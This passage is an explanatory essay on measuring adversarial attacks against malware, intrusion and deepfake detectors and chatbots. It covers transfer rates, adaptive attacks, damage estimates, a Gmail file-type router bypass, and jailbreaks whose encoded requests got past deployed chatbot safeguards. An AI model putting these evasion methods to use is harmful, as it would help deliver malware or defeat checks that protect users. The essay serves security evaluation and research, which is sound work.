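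Suppose two attacks each alter 1,000 malicious files that both the source and target models originally caught. Attack A fools the source on 900 files, and 450 of those also fool the target, so its transfer rate is 50%. Attack B fools the source on 300 files, and 240 of those also fool the target, so its transfer rate is 80%. B has the higher transfer rate, but among files that fool the source, A gets more past the target, 45% of the original 1,000 compared with 24% for B. An attacker who wants files delivered cares about the share of all files that fool the target. Measuring that share requires testing all 1,000 altered files on the target, because a file that fails on the source may still fool the target.

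The transfer rate helps explain why an attack fails. B's designers should improve the search on the source model, while A's should look for changes that depend less on that particular model.

An attack's success on the attacker's own model can be a badly misleading measure of its success against the target detector. In the PDF study, the attacker who knew the algorithm but not the training data lowered the median score to 18% on their own random forest, but the same files had a median score of 37% on PDFRATE. For the attacker who also had the training data, the median was 29% on their own model and 28% on PDFRATE. The attacker who knew less therefore seemed more successful on their own model but did worse against PDFRATE.

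GD-KDE looked even better on its source model, an SVM, where it moved every file well onto the harmless side of the boundary. But when Šrndić and Laskov trained the SVM on the other PDFs, it labelled more than a quarter of the files harmless before the attack. That SVM classified only 61% of PDFRATE's training files correctly, so evading it was a poor test of the attack.

### The average target or the hardest one

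An attacker often doesn't know which detector a company uses, so evaluators test transfer attacks on several targets and then have to combine the results. Suppose two attacks have these success rates, in percent.

| | Target 1 | Target 2 | Target 3 | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack C | 90 | 85 | 20 | 65 | 20 |
| Attack D | 60 | 55 | 50 | 55 | 50 |

C is stronger on average, and D is stronger on its hardest target.

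The average suits a criminal who sends files to many companies and cares only about the total that get through, provided it weights each detector by the share of those companies that use it. A plain average assumes that all three detectors are equally common, which is rarely true. If 80% of the companies use target 3 and 10% use each of the others, 33.5% of C's files and 51.5% of D's get through.

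The lowest evasion rate across the target detectors suits an attacker who has to get into one particular company and wants a guarantee whichever detector it uses. But this rate depends heavily on which detectors are tested. Adding one that stops both attacks completely would reduce both attacks' lowest rates to zero and make the attacks look equal.

If a company runs all three detectors one after another, the evaluator needs the share of files that get past all three, which neither number shows. That share is at most 20% for C and 50% for D, but it could be zero for both. A company that uses only target 3 can ignore the other columns.

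In practice, too, an attack's success rate can vary widely between targets. Fenaux and Kerschbaum list success rates of 89.6%, 82.2% and 45.4% for the transfer attack LGV on three undefended ImageNet classifiers.

### When the detector changes overnight

Retraining a detector makes it a new target, even for an attacker who knew everything about the old version. Šrndić and Laskov chose a version of PDFRATE with fixed training data partly because each update would have made their earlier results outdated.

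elShehaby and Matrawy tested how quickly knowledge goes stale. They built three network intrusion detectors, which look for malicious traffic, and retrained them daily on a mixture of new and older traffic. The retraining data contained no examples of the attacks. The attacker knew one day's version completely and used that knowledge against the same version, then against the versions from one and two days later.

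The headline accuracy figures mix evasions with false alarms, because the attacks altered harmless traffic as well as malicious traffic. Recall, the share of malicious traffic that the detector catches, is a better guide to evasion. The table shows the share missed (100% minus recall) under PGD, an attack that takes many small steps along the gradient. Before the attack, all three detectors caught nearly all of the malicious traffic.

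| Detector | Current knowledge | One day old | Two days old |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple neural network | 49.9 | 10.4 | 13.9 |
| Convolutional network | 8.0 | 3.1 | 1.8 |
| SVM | 100 | 0 | 0 |

Accuracy is the wrong measure here, as the convolutional network's results show. When the attacker had current knowledge, the network's accuracy fell from 99.7% to 58.4%, but it still caught 92% of the malicious traffic. Most of its mistakes were false alarms, which it raised on about 75% of the harmless traffic.

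Even one day's retraining made the attacks far less effective, although the simple neural network missed slightly more on the second day than on the first. The experiment covers only three days and uses traffic recorded in 2018. The attacks changed the detectors' input numbers directly, with no check that real traffic could produce the new values. elShehaby and Matrawy add that a retrained detector may miss inputs that the old version caught.

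An attack that doesn't depend on the model's details shouldn't suffer much from retraining. Suppose an attacker who knows nothing about the simple neural network adds random padding to the traffic and gets 30% of it through every day. PGD gets 49.9% through on the first day, but averages only 24.7% over the three days if both attackers send the same amount each day. For detectors that change often, an evaluator should report success rates separately by how old the attacker's knowledge of the detector is.

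Attackers may also have difficulty getting fresh knowledge of the detector. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* notes that outsiders usually can't send test queries to a company's intrusion detector, let alone read its gradients.

### Attacks redesigned for the defence

Defenders also change their detectors in response to particular attacks, but a fixed attack stays the same whatever the defence. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an adaptive attack as one built after the defence is complete, by an attacker who knows the defence and is limited only by the threat model. If the defender then changes the defence, the attacker has to account for the new version.

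PDFRATE's designers had proposed protecting it by altering some of the malicious training files in the way they expected attackers to. Šrndić and Laskov tested this defense on their own copy of PDFRATE. It worked well against the expected attack, but detection accuracy fell below 10% against mimicry. When they trained the detector on mimicry instead, it resisted mimicry. An attack can therefore fail because the defender has seen it in advance, and such a failure is little evidence of how the detector would handle whatever the attacker tried next.

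A fixed attack can also fail because its objective doesn't suit the defence. *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)* (Yu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examines a defence that gives each image class a "dummy" partner. If the classifier puts a picture of a cat in the dummy cat class, the defence converts the answer back to "cat". AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks, tries to push an image out of its true class, but tends to push it into the dummy partner, so the final answer is still correct. The defended classifier kept 58.61% accuracy under AutoAttack but only 29.52% under an attack with the same perturbation budget that pushes images out of both classes, so about half of the apparent robustness came from testing with an unsuitable attack.

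Tramèr and colleagues showed in 2020 that even tests described as adaptive could be too weak. They examined 13 defences from leading machine learning conferences, almost all of which the designers had already tested with an adaptive attack. They got past all 13, in most cases reducing accuracy to that of an undefended classifier. A common mistake in the original tests was to reuse an attack adapted to an earlier defence. The attacks by Tramèr and colleagues used known techniques and were simpler than those in the original papers, but no single strategy would have worked on every defence.

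The lesson still holds for chatbots. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 recent defences with adaptive attacks. The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defences, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

Zhang and colleagues studied detectors of spam, malware and malicious network traffic, and found that combining several models doesn't guarantee robustness. An adaptive attack, which adjusts its mixture of attack methods to the defence, easily defeated simple combinations. They report that their training method resists this attack, but a better attack might still defeat it.

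The size of the gap between fixed and adaptive attacks is harder to establish. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compares them on defences against prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in text that an AI agent will read. Adaptive attacks succeeded up to 50% of the time against some defences that stopped most fixed attacks. However, the fixed attacks were tested on 420 cases and the adaptive attacks on only 40, chosen from the vulnerable ones to save money. If an adaptive attack succeeded on 20 of those 40 and failed on all the other cases, its success rate across the 420 would be under 5%. A fair comparison would give both success rates on the same 40 cases.

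Adaptation also makes it unclear what counts as "the attack". Suppose researchers rebuild an attack for each of two defences, and it succeeds 90% of the time against one and 40% against the other. The second defence may be better, or the researchers may have spent a month attacking the first and a day attacking the second. Running the same program against both makes the test repeatable but favours a defence designed with that program in mind. Giving the same people the same information and time for each defence is fairer, but they will learn from the first before they attack the second.

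An AI agent is easier to hold constant, because an evaluator can start it afresh for each defence with the same instructions and computing budget. Carlini and colleagues do something close to this in AutoAdvExBench, where a program can check success by measuring the classifier's accuracy on the altered images. Agents broke some of the benchmark's defences, which shows that adaptive attacks can be partly automated, although Tramèr and colleagues had insisted that they "cannot be automated". Such a score measures how well the agent builds attacks within a given budget, and the attack itself may differ for every defence.

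## From evasion to damage

In their survey, Pendleton and colleagues treat damage separately from evasion capability, as part of the cost of incidents, which includes direct financial losses, bad publicity and the work of recovery. They wrote that researchers understood such measures "very little". Ideally, they thought, researchers could predict the cost of future incidents, perhaps from factors such as how long the defender takes to notice an attack. The evasion rate is another factor, but the others can vary so much that the attack with the higher evasion rate does less harm.

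### A damage calculation for one company

Suppose a criminal emails altered malware to a company's staff. Each file meets a learned filter on the mail server and then a second scanner on the recipient's computer. The expected damage is

*r* × *T* × *P* × *V* × *L*,

where *r* is the number of files sent per day, *T* the number of days until the company responds, *P* the chance that a file passes every layer, *V* the chance that a file that has passed still works, and *L* the average loss per working file delivered. If staff open 5% of the files and an infection costs $20,000 on average, *L* is $1,000.

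| | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Files sent per day | 500 | 500 |
| Days until the company responds | 10 | 3 |
| Share that passes the learned filter | 60% | 90% |
| Share of those that also passes the scanner | 10% | 10% |
| Share of those that still works | 80% | 50% |
| Working files delivered | 240 | 67.5 |
| Expected damage | $240,000 | $67,500 |

A does over three times as much damage as B, even though B is much better at evading the learned filter. B breaks half of its files, so staff complain about attachments that crash, and the company finds the attack within three days.

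Some of A's damage would have happened anyway. If the filter misses 5% of unaltered malware, all of which works, and everything else stays the same, the criminal could do $25,000 of damage without altering anything, so the attack adds $215,000.

The response time matters as much as the evasion rate. If the company stopped attack A after one day instead of ten, the damage would fall to $24,000, even though the filter would be just as easy to evade.

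### When one alteration defeats several layers

The scanner's 10% is its miss rate on files that the filter has already let through. Testing the scanner alone would give its miss rate on all altered files, which can be very different.

Suppose the filter misses 300 of 1,000 altered files and the scanner misses 200 of the same 1,000. Multiplying 30% by 20% suggests that 60 files get past both. That is right only if the two make their mistakes independently. If the scanner misses only files that the filter also misses, 200 get through, and if they never miss the same file, none do. For miss rates *m*₁ and *m*₂, the share that passes both layers can be anywhere between

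max(0, *m*₁ + *m*₂ − 1) and min(*m*₁, *m*₂).

A third layer that also misses 20% would cut the product of the miss rates to 1.2%, but the true share that all three layers miss could still be 20%. Layers trained on similar data, or that use the same features, are especially likely to make the same mistakes.

Malinin and Gales (2018), in *Prior Networks for Detection of Adversarial Attacks*, measured passage through two layers directly. Their first layer classifies images. The second flags an image as a possible attack if the model is unusually uncertain about it. Earlier studies had scored attack detectors separately from whether the attack had fooled the classifier, so Malinin and Gales defined

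joint success rate = (attacked images that get a wrong label and no flag) ÷ (all attacked images).

Three attacks took no account of the second layer, yet two of them still had joint success rates above 90% against an ordinary network. These attacks raised the model's confidence above its level on normal photographs, so the alteration that caused the misclassification also avoided the flag. Against a network trained to give uncertain predictions on unfamiliar and attacked images, the same attacks succeeded jointly at most 15% of the time.

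The joint success rate depends on how uncertain the model must be before it flags an image. Malinin and Gales chose the uncertainty threshold at which the joint success rate equals the share of normal images wrongly flagged. The 90% joint success rate therefore describes a detector that also flags 90% of normal images. Nobody would use such a detector, and one that flagged fewer images would let more attacks through.

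The choice of second layer can change the result greatly. Zhang, Chang and Lee (2020), in *Confusing and Detecting ML Adversarial Attacks with Injected Attractors*, tested the DeepFool attack on CIFAR-10 classifiers and counted it as successful only when the image also escaped detection. It succeeded 78.5%, 90.8% and 98.5% of the time against three existing detectors, but only 1.9% against their own defence. The 1.9% result depends on the attacker not taking the defended model apart to recover the original classifier, a weakness they acknowledge.

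### Gmail's file-type router

An attacker may also be able to avoid a layer instead of fooling it. Nasr and colleagues found a way to do this in Gmail. Running the most thorough malware scanners on every attachment would be slow and expensive, so Gmail scans in stages. A fast scanner first looks for the signatures of known malware. A router then identifies the file's type and sends the file to a specialised scanner for that type, such as one for PDFs or Windows programs.

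The router includes Magika, a neural network that reads only the first, middle and last 512 bytes of a file. If the router misclassifies a malicious PDF as a Windows program, the PDF scanner never receives it. One small alteration can therefore defeat both the router and the PDF scanner, however good that scanner is.

Google had published Magika with the same parameters that Gmail used, so Nasr and colleagues could attack it with full knowledge of the model. They started with ten files of each of 113 types, without selecting for malicious ones, and ignored whether the altered files would still open. Changing five bytes made Magika misclassify the file in 90% of cases.

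They then changed only bytes that other programs ignore, such as comments, in seven common formats including PDF, Word and JavaScript. This was the test in which changing 13 bytes fooled Magika 90% of the time.

The 90% is only the rate at which Magika made mistakes, but the paper's abstract goes straight from it to sending malware over Gmail. A malicious file also has to get past the signature scanner, Gmail's rules about file names, any other file-type tools and whichever scanner it finally reaches. Suppose half of a criminal's files get past the signature scanner, the router sends 90% of those to the wrong scanner, and that scanner misses 60% of them. Then 27% of the files get through.

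Nasr and colleagues tested the whole system only as a proof of concept. They picked a malicious PDF that popular antivirus scanners already missed, so the signature stage was little obstacle. Gmail appeared to send any file with a name ending in ".pdf" to the PDF scanner, regardless of Magika's output, so the researchers removed that ending. They also altered the file so that older file-type tools would misidentify it. Gmail then delivered it to a second account they controlled.

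This proves that malware could get through by this route, but one hand-picked file is not enough to estimate a success rate. Removing the file extension also makes the file less dangerous, because the recipient's computer may not know how to open it. The PDF opened normally without it on Ubuntu 22, a version of Linux, but on other systems the attacker might have to persuade the recipient to restore the extension.

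The researchers then looked for a defence. Retraining Magika and keeping the new version secret cut the attack's success rate to 35% for ten-byte changes, but an attacker could recover most of the loss by training several substitute models. Training Magika on attacked files helped against small changes, but extending this defence to 15-byte changes reduced accuracy on ordinary files from 99% to below 90%.

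The defence Google adopted scrambles the bytes with a secret key before Magika reads them. An attacker who trained 512 substitute models, each with a different key, had to change 50 bytes to succeed 20% of the time. Some of those successes may be ordinary mistakes, since changing many bytes at random can also confuse the defended model.

The fall from 90% to 20% reflects a change in the attacker's knowledge as well as the scrambling. The first attacker had the model's parameters, and the second had neither the parameters nor the key. Both rates are for the router alone. If the other stages worked as in the example above, the share of files getting through Gmail would fall from 27% to 6%, but Nasr and colleagues didn't measure either share.

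### Malware that no longer works

Changing a single byte can break a program, and broken malware does no harm. *A Survey on Adversarial Attacks for Malware Analysis* (2021) judged that most attacks at the time failed to keep malware working, and that researchers had few ways to check whether it still worked.

The usual way to check whether an altered file still works is to run it and the original in a sandbox, an isolated environment that records what a program does, and compare the records. *Tarallo* (2025), a study of attacks on detectors that monitor a program's behaviour, did this five times for each file and found that 89% of the altered files kept their function. *Generic Black-Box End-to-End Attack* (2017) reports that all 18,000 of its altered files kept theirs. In one of its tests, an altered version of WannaCry, a program that encrypts people's files and demands a ransom, got past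 the detector and still encrypted files.

If 11% of altered files break, the number of harmful evasions may fall by more than 11%. Suppose 600 of 1,000 altered files evade a detector and 110 of the 1,000 no longer work. If breakage is equally common among the evading files, 534 of them can still do harm. But a detector that monitors behaviour is more likely to accept a program that does nothing, so broken files may be more common among those that evade it. If all 110 broken files are among the 600, only 490 can do harm. To count the harmful evasions, an evaluator has to check whether the evading files still work, not just test a sample of all altered files.

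The check also needs a baseline, because some malware samples don't work to begin with. In *When the Guard failed the Droid* (2020), a study of Android malware, 90% of the original apps worked in the test environment, and some of the altered apps lost much of their function. *Binary Black-box Evasion Attacks Against Deep Learning-based Static Malware Detectors* (2020) excluded more than 90% of its original dataset because the files didn't work, which left 6,037. If the excluded files had been kept, most of the evasions counted could have come from files that were already harmless.

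Some malware detects that it is running in a sandbox and behaves differently. A program that does nothing in a sandbox will produce the same record before and after an alteration, even if the alteration broke it. For this reason, *Creating Valid Adversarial Examples of Malware* tests each type of change on harmless programs before using it on malware. This is quick but a weaker test of the finished files, because changes that are safe individually may break a program when combined, and malware may be more fragile than the harmless programs.

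*MAB-Malware* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2020) builds the check into the attack. The program first removes any changes that the evasion doesn't need, which makes breakage less likely. It then compares the file's behaviour with the original's. If they differ, the file goes back into the queue and doesn't count as a success. An evasion rate measured this way already includes *V*, so multiplying by *V* again would underestimate the damage.

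### Answers that are too poor to use

A jailbroken chatbot can likewise give an answer that is no use to the attacker. This is hard to measure, because few people can judge whether instructions for a weapon would work. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, therefore used questions with known answers. They made chat models refuse harmless questions about maths or biology, jailbroke the models, and checked the answers. Their measure is

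jailbreak tax = (original accuracy − jailbroken accuracy) ÷ original accuracy,

where the original accuracy is the model's score before it learned to refuse, and the jailbroken accuracy covers only the questions it answered.

With Llama 3.1 70B, the PAIR attack reduced accuracy on school maths problems by about 91%, while an attack that fills the prompt with example answers had little effect. Attacks with similar success rates often had very different taxes, or relative losses of accuracy. Suppose a model normally gets 94% of questions right. A jailbreak that gets the model to answer 99% of them, with a tax of 90%, yields correct answers to about 9%. One that gets it to answer only 40%, with a tax of 2%, yields correct answers to about 37%, roughly four times as many.

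Nikolić and colleagues found that the jailbreak tax was about as high for larger models as for smaller ones. But Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, found that stronger models lost less accuracy when they tested 28 jailbreaks on more recent Claude models, using five sets of mostly biological multiple-choice questions. Accuracy fell by an average of 33.1% for Haiku 4.5, the weakest model, and 7.7% for Opus 4.6 at its highest reasoning setting. Most of the jailbreaks disguise the request in a code, and stronger models are better at reading the codes.

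The strongest attack tested also got past Anthropic's deployed safeguards. Depending on the model, it evaded them on 92% to 100% of 25 harmful requests and reduced accuracy on the question sets by less than 5%. With so few requests, the 92% figure has a 95% confidence interval of about 75% to 98%. Some complicated codes evaded the safeguards on 52% to 92% of requests but reduced the model's accuracy by about a third.

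Zhu and colleagues advise developers not to assume that jailbreaks will make a model much less useful. That seems right for single questions, but small losses can add up over a long project. If someone needs 20 correct answers in a row and can't spot mistakes, losing 7.7% of accuracy on each cuts the chance of getting all 20 right by about 80%. Someone who notices mistakes and asks again would lose much less. In a preliminary test where the model worked as an agent on a longer task, several jailbreaks reduced performance by 40% on average.

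### Combining evasion with the rest of an attack

An attack tree is a diagram with the attacker's goal at the top and the ways of reaching it as branches below. Yamaguchi and Aoki (2023), in *Attack Tree Analysis for Adversarial Evasion Attacks*, use such trees to combine measured error rates with the other steps an attacker must take. For each scenario, they calculate

probability = *e* × *f* × (the probabilities of the other steps, multiplied together),

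where *e* is the classifier's error rate under the attack and *f* is a number from 0 to 1 that is higher for attacks that are easier to use. If a scenario allows several attacks, they take the one with the highest *e* × *f*. They then average the scenarios, giving more weight to those that they expect attackers to choose more often.

In one scenario, an attacker puts stickers on a stop sign so that a self-driving car misreads it. The attacker must first get information about the model the car uses, then place the stickers. If *e* is 0.8, *f* is 0.7 and each step has a probability of 0.1, the scenario's probability is 0.0056. Yamaguchi and Aoki calculated a probability of 0.0000539, or roughly 1 in 19,000, for their whole road-sign system.

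The error rates come from experiments on 50 images, but the researchers had to assume most of the other numbers, including probabilities between 0.01 and 0.1 for the ordinary steps. These assumptions largely determine the result, however carefully someone measures the evasion. In the sticker example, lowering the probability of both ordinary steps from 0.1 to 0.01 would make the result 100 times smaller, while a perfect attack (*e* = 1) would make it only 25% larger.

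The method is more useful for comparing defences on the same system. Yamaguchi and Aoki tested several defences on a classifier of clothing images. Training the classifier on attacked images stopped most attacks that use a substitute model, but made it more vulnerable to one query-based attack in what they considered the easiest scenario. The total probability rose from 0.00105 to 0.00158, so the system became less safe by this measure.

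Blocking accounts that send too many queries did much better, cutting the probability to about 1/37 of its original value. The size of that drop depends partly on the assumption, built into the weights, that attackers favour queries. These results are all probabilities, so calculating damage would also require the number of attempts and the loss per success.

### From red-team effort to expected harm

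*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) extends its analysis to damage. In it, a hypothetical developer makes a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use, for an AI assistant that could help a novice cause large-scale harm.

The developer measures evasion in time. A red team, whose members are paid to break the safeguards, tries to get answers to a set of harmful requests. The developer records how long each member takes and grades each answer from 0, for no help at all, to 1, for an answer as helpful as the assistant would give without safeguards. A separate test estimates how much time an attacker would lose to account bans. The expected damage per year is then

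*a* × *D* × ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*,

where *a* is the number of attempts per year, *D* the average damage per success, *p*(*t*) the chance of success for someone who spends time *t*, and *f*(*t*) the distribution of the time people are willing to spend.

Safeguards work by slowing people down. If someone can make *Q* requests a day without safeguards, then *r* requests take *r*/*Q* days. If evading the safeguards for those requests takes another *E*(*r*) days, then

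*p*_with(*r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*)) = *p*_without(*r*/*Q*).

In other words, the attacker reaches the same chance of success, but later.

Suppose ten people a year make an attempt, a success does $100 million of damage, and anyone who gets 90 answers has a 5% chance of succeeding. Without safeguards, 90 answers take 30 days, and 60% of the ten would keep going that long. The expected damage is 10 × 0.6 × 0.05 × $100 million, or $30 million a year. If the red team's results imply that evading the safeguards adds 60 days, and only 10% would keep going for 90 days, the expected damage falls to $5 million a year. To find how much of the damage the assistant causes, the developer subtracts the damage expected if the assistant didn't exist.

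This makes the value of a new jailbreak easy to calculate. If the jailbreak cut the extra time from 60 days to 5, and 55% of people would keep going for 35 days, the expected damage would rise to $27.5 million a year. The same jailbreak would matter far less if nearly everyone gave up within a week, or if nearly everyone would spend six months.

The damage doesn't rise as soon as the jailbreak appears, because each attempt still takes weeks. Clymer and colleagues simulated a sudden and complete failure of the safeguards. With their example numbers, the risk took three months to exceed the developer's limit, so a policy of responding within one month was fast enough. That policy would be much too slow for harm that someone could cause in a few days.

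Clymer and colleagues call this a "toy model with highly uncertain parameters". They accept that some of its assumptions are false, but argue that a developer can choose ones that overestimate the risk. That makes the result more useful as an upper limit than as a prediction.

### Why the predictions are so uncertain

The simulation assumes that a new jailbreak doesn't change how many people attempt attacks. That is doubtful, because an attack that becomes cheap and easy should attract more attackers. In the email example, if someone released attack A as a free tool and the number of files rose from 500 to 5,000 a day, the expected damage would be ten times as high at the same evasion rate.

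A better filter may also persuade criminals to give up, in which case the company gains more than you would expect from the fall in the evasion rate. Or they may move on to another company, so that much of the damage happens elsewhere. A developer could allow for extra attempts by assuming a high number from the start, but Clymer and colleagues warn that overly cautious estimates risk "crying wolf".

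The average loss can also hide rare, very large losses. The $20,000 per infection in the email example could be the average of 999 infections that cost $2,000 each and one that costs about $18 million. Attack A causes 12 infections on average. With exactly 12, there is a 98.8% chance that none of them is an $18 million infection and the company loses $24,000. Otherwise it loses over $18 million. The expected damage of $240,000 is ten times the likely loss and less than 2% of the rare one.

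Past losses are then a poor guide to future ones. After 100 infections, a company would have a 90% chance of never having seen an expensive one. In that case, it would estimate the average loss at $2,000, a tenth of the true figure.

Few companies have even that much data. Pendleton and colleagues describe a measure of incident costs, but it covers only detected incidents, so it may miss attacks that evade every detector. Attempted attacks are easier to count, at least when a defence blocks them. Their survey cites a Microsoft report that 21.2% of the computers in its data encountered malware in 2013, and notes that far fewer were infected. The only cost the survey quotes, $500,000 per incident, is for repairing the damage from attacks by insiders, who may not need to evade a malware filter.

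We may not need the average loss per infection to compare two attacks. If A and B deliver the same malware to the same company, and each infection costs the same on average, A does about 3.6 times as much damage as B whether an infection costs $2,000 or $2 million. But if the company takes longer to notice A, each of A's infections may also have more time to spread, which would make the ratio higher.

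## Whether the measures can be combined into one ranking

An attack can be measured by its success rate, the size of the changes it makes, the resources it uses, and how much the attacker must know about the detector. Attacks that do well on one measure often do badly on another. Ranking them means either placing one attack above another only when it is better on every measure, or deciding how much each measure counts.

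### When one attack is better in every respect

Attack A is at least as strong as attack B if it evades the detector on every input where B does, using no more resources and no more knowledge. If A is also better in at least one of these respects, it dominates B. This comparison is hard to dispute because nobody has to decide how many extra resources a success is worth.

Suppose we try to get ten fake photographs past a detector with each of three attacks that need the same knowledge. We measure how much each attack alters a photograph by the loss of similarity to the original, using SSIM, which is 1 for identical images.

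| | Photographs that get through | Success rate | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack A | 1 to 8 | 80% | 0.60 |
| Attack B | 1 to 6 | 60% | 0.85 |
| Attack C | 6 to 10 | 50% | 0.95 |

A evades the detector on every photograph that B does and on two more, but it alters the photographs more than B does. C alters its photographs least and is the only attack that works on photographs 9 and 10, but it fails on the first five. No attack dominates another, so all three pairs stay unranked.

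Larger tests make dominance rarer. Suppose two equally good attacks get different results on *d* inputs, and each attack is equally likely to be the one that succeeds on any of them. The chance that the same attack succeeds on all *d* is 2 × (½)^*d*, which is 0.2% for ten inputs. A pair that is unranked also stays unranked when another requirement, such as computing time, is added.

Pendleton and colleagues list measures for other kinds of attack, and the one that compares sets of routes to the attacker's goal works in the same way. Someone who knows a system well might be able to list every route into it, but nobody can list every file a criminal might send. One attack may dominate another on 1,000 files and no longer do so when an evaluator adds one more.

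Results from Korgialas, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *ARMOR++*, show how strict the rule is in practice. Their attack, also called ARMOR++, uses language models to choose and mix five kinds of image change. They prepared altered images on three source models and tested them on deepfake detectors that the attack had never queried. ARMOR++ got 316 of 713 AI-generated faces past one of these detectors, ViT-B/16, which was more than any of the 12 attacks they compared it with.

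ARMOR++ doesn't dominate ten of the 12 other attacks, because each succeeded on at least one image where ARMOR++ failed. ARMOR, an older version, succeeded on 40 such images, and AA-PGD on 23. The other two attacks, PBO and RL-PPO, succeeded on only two images each, and ARMOR++ succeeded on those as well. But ARMOR++ made about 13,400 passes through the source models per image, compared with 2,500 for PBO and 1,500 for RL-PPO, so it dominates none of the 12 if computation is also compared. A rule that can't rank an attack with a 44% success rate above one with 0.3% is too strict for most purposes.

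### Multiplying success by similarity

A single score always gives a ranking. Korgialas and colleagues report a weighted success rate, in which each success counts in proportion to the altered image's similarity to the original:

weighted success rate = (sum of SSIM over the successful images) ÷ (all images).

They describe it as a secondary measure. It changes the order of two of the older attacks on ViT-B/16.

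| | Success rate | Average SSIM | Weighted success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA-PGD | 19.6% | 0.559 | 0.108 |
| TI-FGSM | 15.1% | 0.904 | 0.136 |

On a second set of higher-quality faces, AA-PGD stayed narrowly ahead by the weighted rate, with 0.083 against 0.080.

The formula treats a success with an SSIM of 0.5 as worth half of one with an SSIM of 1, which is only one of many possible choices. To give similarity more or less weight, we can raise it to a power *w*:

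score = success rate × SSIM^*w*.

With *w* = 0 only success counts, and *w* = 1 gives the weighted success rate. The three constructed attacks then score as follows.

| *w* | Attack A | Attack B | Attack C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | **0.80** | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.48 | **0.51** | 0.475 |
| 2 | 0.29 | 0.43 | **0.45** |

Attack A ranks first when *w* is below about 0.83, B when it is between about 0.83 and 1.64, and C when it is above about 1.64. The order of AA-PGD and TI-FGSM changes at a *w* of about 0.54, so taking the square root of SSIM (*w* = 0.5) would put AA-PGD back ahead of TI-FGSM.

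Two attacks always have such a crossing point when one has the higher success rate and the other the higher similarity. If one attack is higher on both, it ranks above the other whatever the weight. ARMOR++, with a success rate of 44.3% and an average SSIM of 0.691, is higher than AA-PGD on both.

The SSIM figures for ARMOR++ must describe different sets of altered images, though. Korgialas and colleagues also report an SSIM of about 0.98 on the source models, where the attack succeeded on every image. If both figures described the same set, the average over all the images could be at most 0.443 × 0.691 + 0.557 × 1, or 0.86. It is unclear which set an attacker would end up with.

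An attack's other requirements are harder to include in a single ranking than similarity, which at least has a scale. The knowledge an attack needs, for example, has no common unit. AttackBench's optimality score needs no weights because it uses only distance, but adding an attack to its pool can reverse the order of two already in it.

### DeepSec and its averages

DeepSec, a platform that Ling and colleagues presented in 2019, was an early attempt to measure attacks in many ways at once. Its ten attack measures covered how often and how confidently the classifier was wrong, how much the image changed, whether the altered image still fooled the classifier after blurring or compression, and how long the attack took to run.

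Carlini (2019) argued in *A critique of the DEEPSEC Platform for Security Analysis of Deep Learning Models* that DeepSec's results were misleading, partly because they were averaged over different threat models. A robustness score of 60% meant that an attacker would fail 60% of the time if they chose the L-infinity norm 50% of the time, L2 45% of the time and L0 5% of the time, then picked a random attack for that norm. No attacker chooses attacks this way. The weights presumably came from how many attacks of each kind DeepSec included, in which case adding a few L0 attacks would have changed every defence's score.

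On CIFAR-10, the averages also ranked a defence called NAT first, although stronger attacks had already shown that it was less robust than another defence under every norm.

Some of the individual measurements were also faulty. DeepSec reported that the FGSM attack fooled a digit classifier 30.4% of the time, but Carlini's own version reached 66% on the same model. The JSMA attack succeeded 76% of the time in DeepSec and 95% of the time with its official code. Carlini checked four attacks and one defence and found at least one significant flaw in each.

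DeepSec gave no margins of error. When Carlini ran DeepSec's FGSM code 16 times, the success rate averaged 32.7% with a standard deviation of 6.8 points. At that level of variation, two runs of the same attack would differ by roughly 10 points or more about a third of the time, which is enough to change many rankings.

One comparison put two attacks in the wrong order because their success rates had different denominators. Against one defence, DeepSec reported a success rate of 39% for an attack called LLC and only 16.3% for ILLC, its stronger, iterative version. But it tested LLC on only the 134 images, out of 1,000, that fooled an undefended classifier, and ILLC on all 1,000. LLC therefore got about 52 images past the defence and ILLC got 163.

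Combining the measures could not have fixed these errors, and a single score would have made them harder to find. For example, Carlini noticed that attacks on a digit classifier succeeded less often with a budget of 0.6 than with 0.2, which an average over budgets would have hidden. A larger budget should never lower the success rate, because the attacker can still make the smaller changes.

### Whether the measures agree

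*CANARY* (2023) turns 26 measures of attacks and classifiers into scores using item response theory, a method for estimating students' ability from their exam answers. The method assumes that every item reflects a single underlying trait. That is reasonable for a maths exam if students who are good at algebra tend to be good at geometry. For attacks, it would mean that those with high success rates also tend to do well on image quality and efficiency.

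If the measures agreed, most weightings would give a similar order, but if they are unrelated, the weights largely determine the ranking.

Curl, Ampomah and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, looked for such agreement in medical imaging. They ran seven attacks at five budgets, from 2/255 to 32/255, on seven image classifiers and four sets of medical images. They tested 3,500 combinations, including attacks built on one model and used on another. The correlation between success rate and SSIM was −0.11, so the two shared about 1% of their variation. The correlation between success rate and L2 distance was 0.03.

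SSIM and L2 distance, by contrast, had a correlation of −0.96. A third measure, PSNR, ranked the results in exactly the opposite order to L2 distance, as expected, since both are calculated from the squared changes to the pixels. Including both PSNR and L2 distance in a score would mostly count the same thing twice.

The low correlations with success are weaker evidence than they look, because many of the counted successes may not have been caused by the attack. Curl and colleagues used classifiers trained on ordinary photographs, with no further training on medical images, and counted every image that a classifier got wrong after the attack. Such a classifier would get many medical images wrong even without an attack. This may be why the success rate of transferred attacks on one family of models rose only from 75.5% to 79.0% as the budget grew 16-fold. If most of the counted successes were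 ordinary mistakes, the success rate couldn't depend much on the size of the change. A better test would use classifiers trained for the task and count only images they originally got right.

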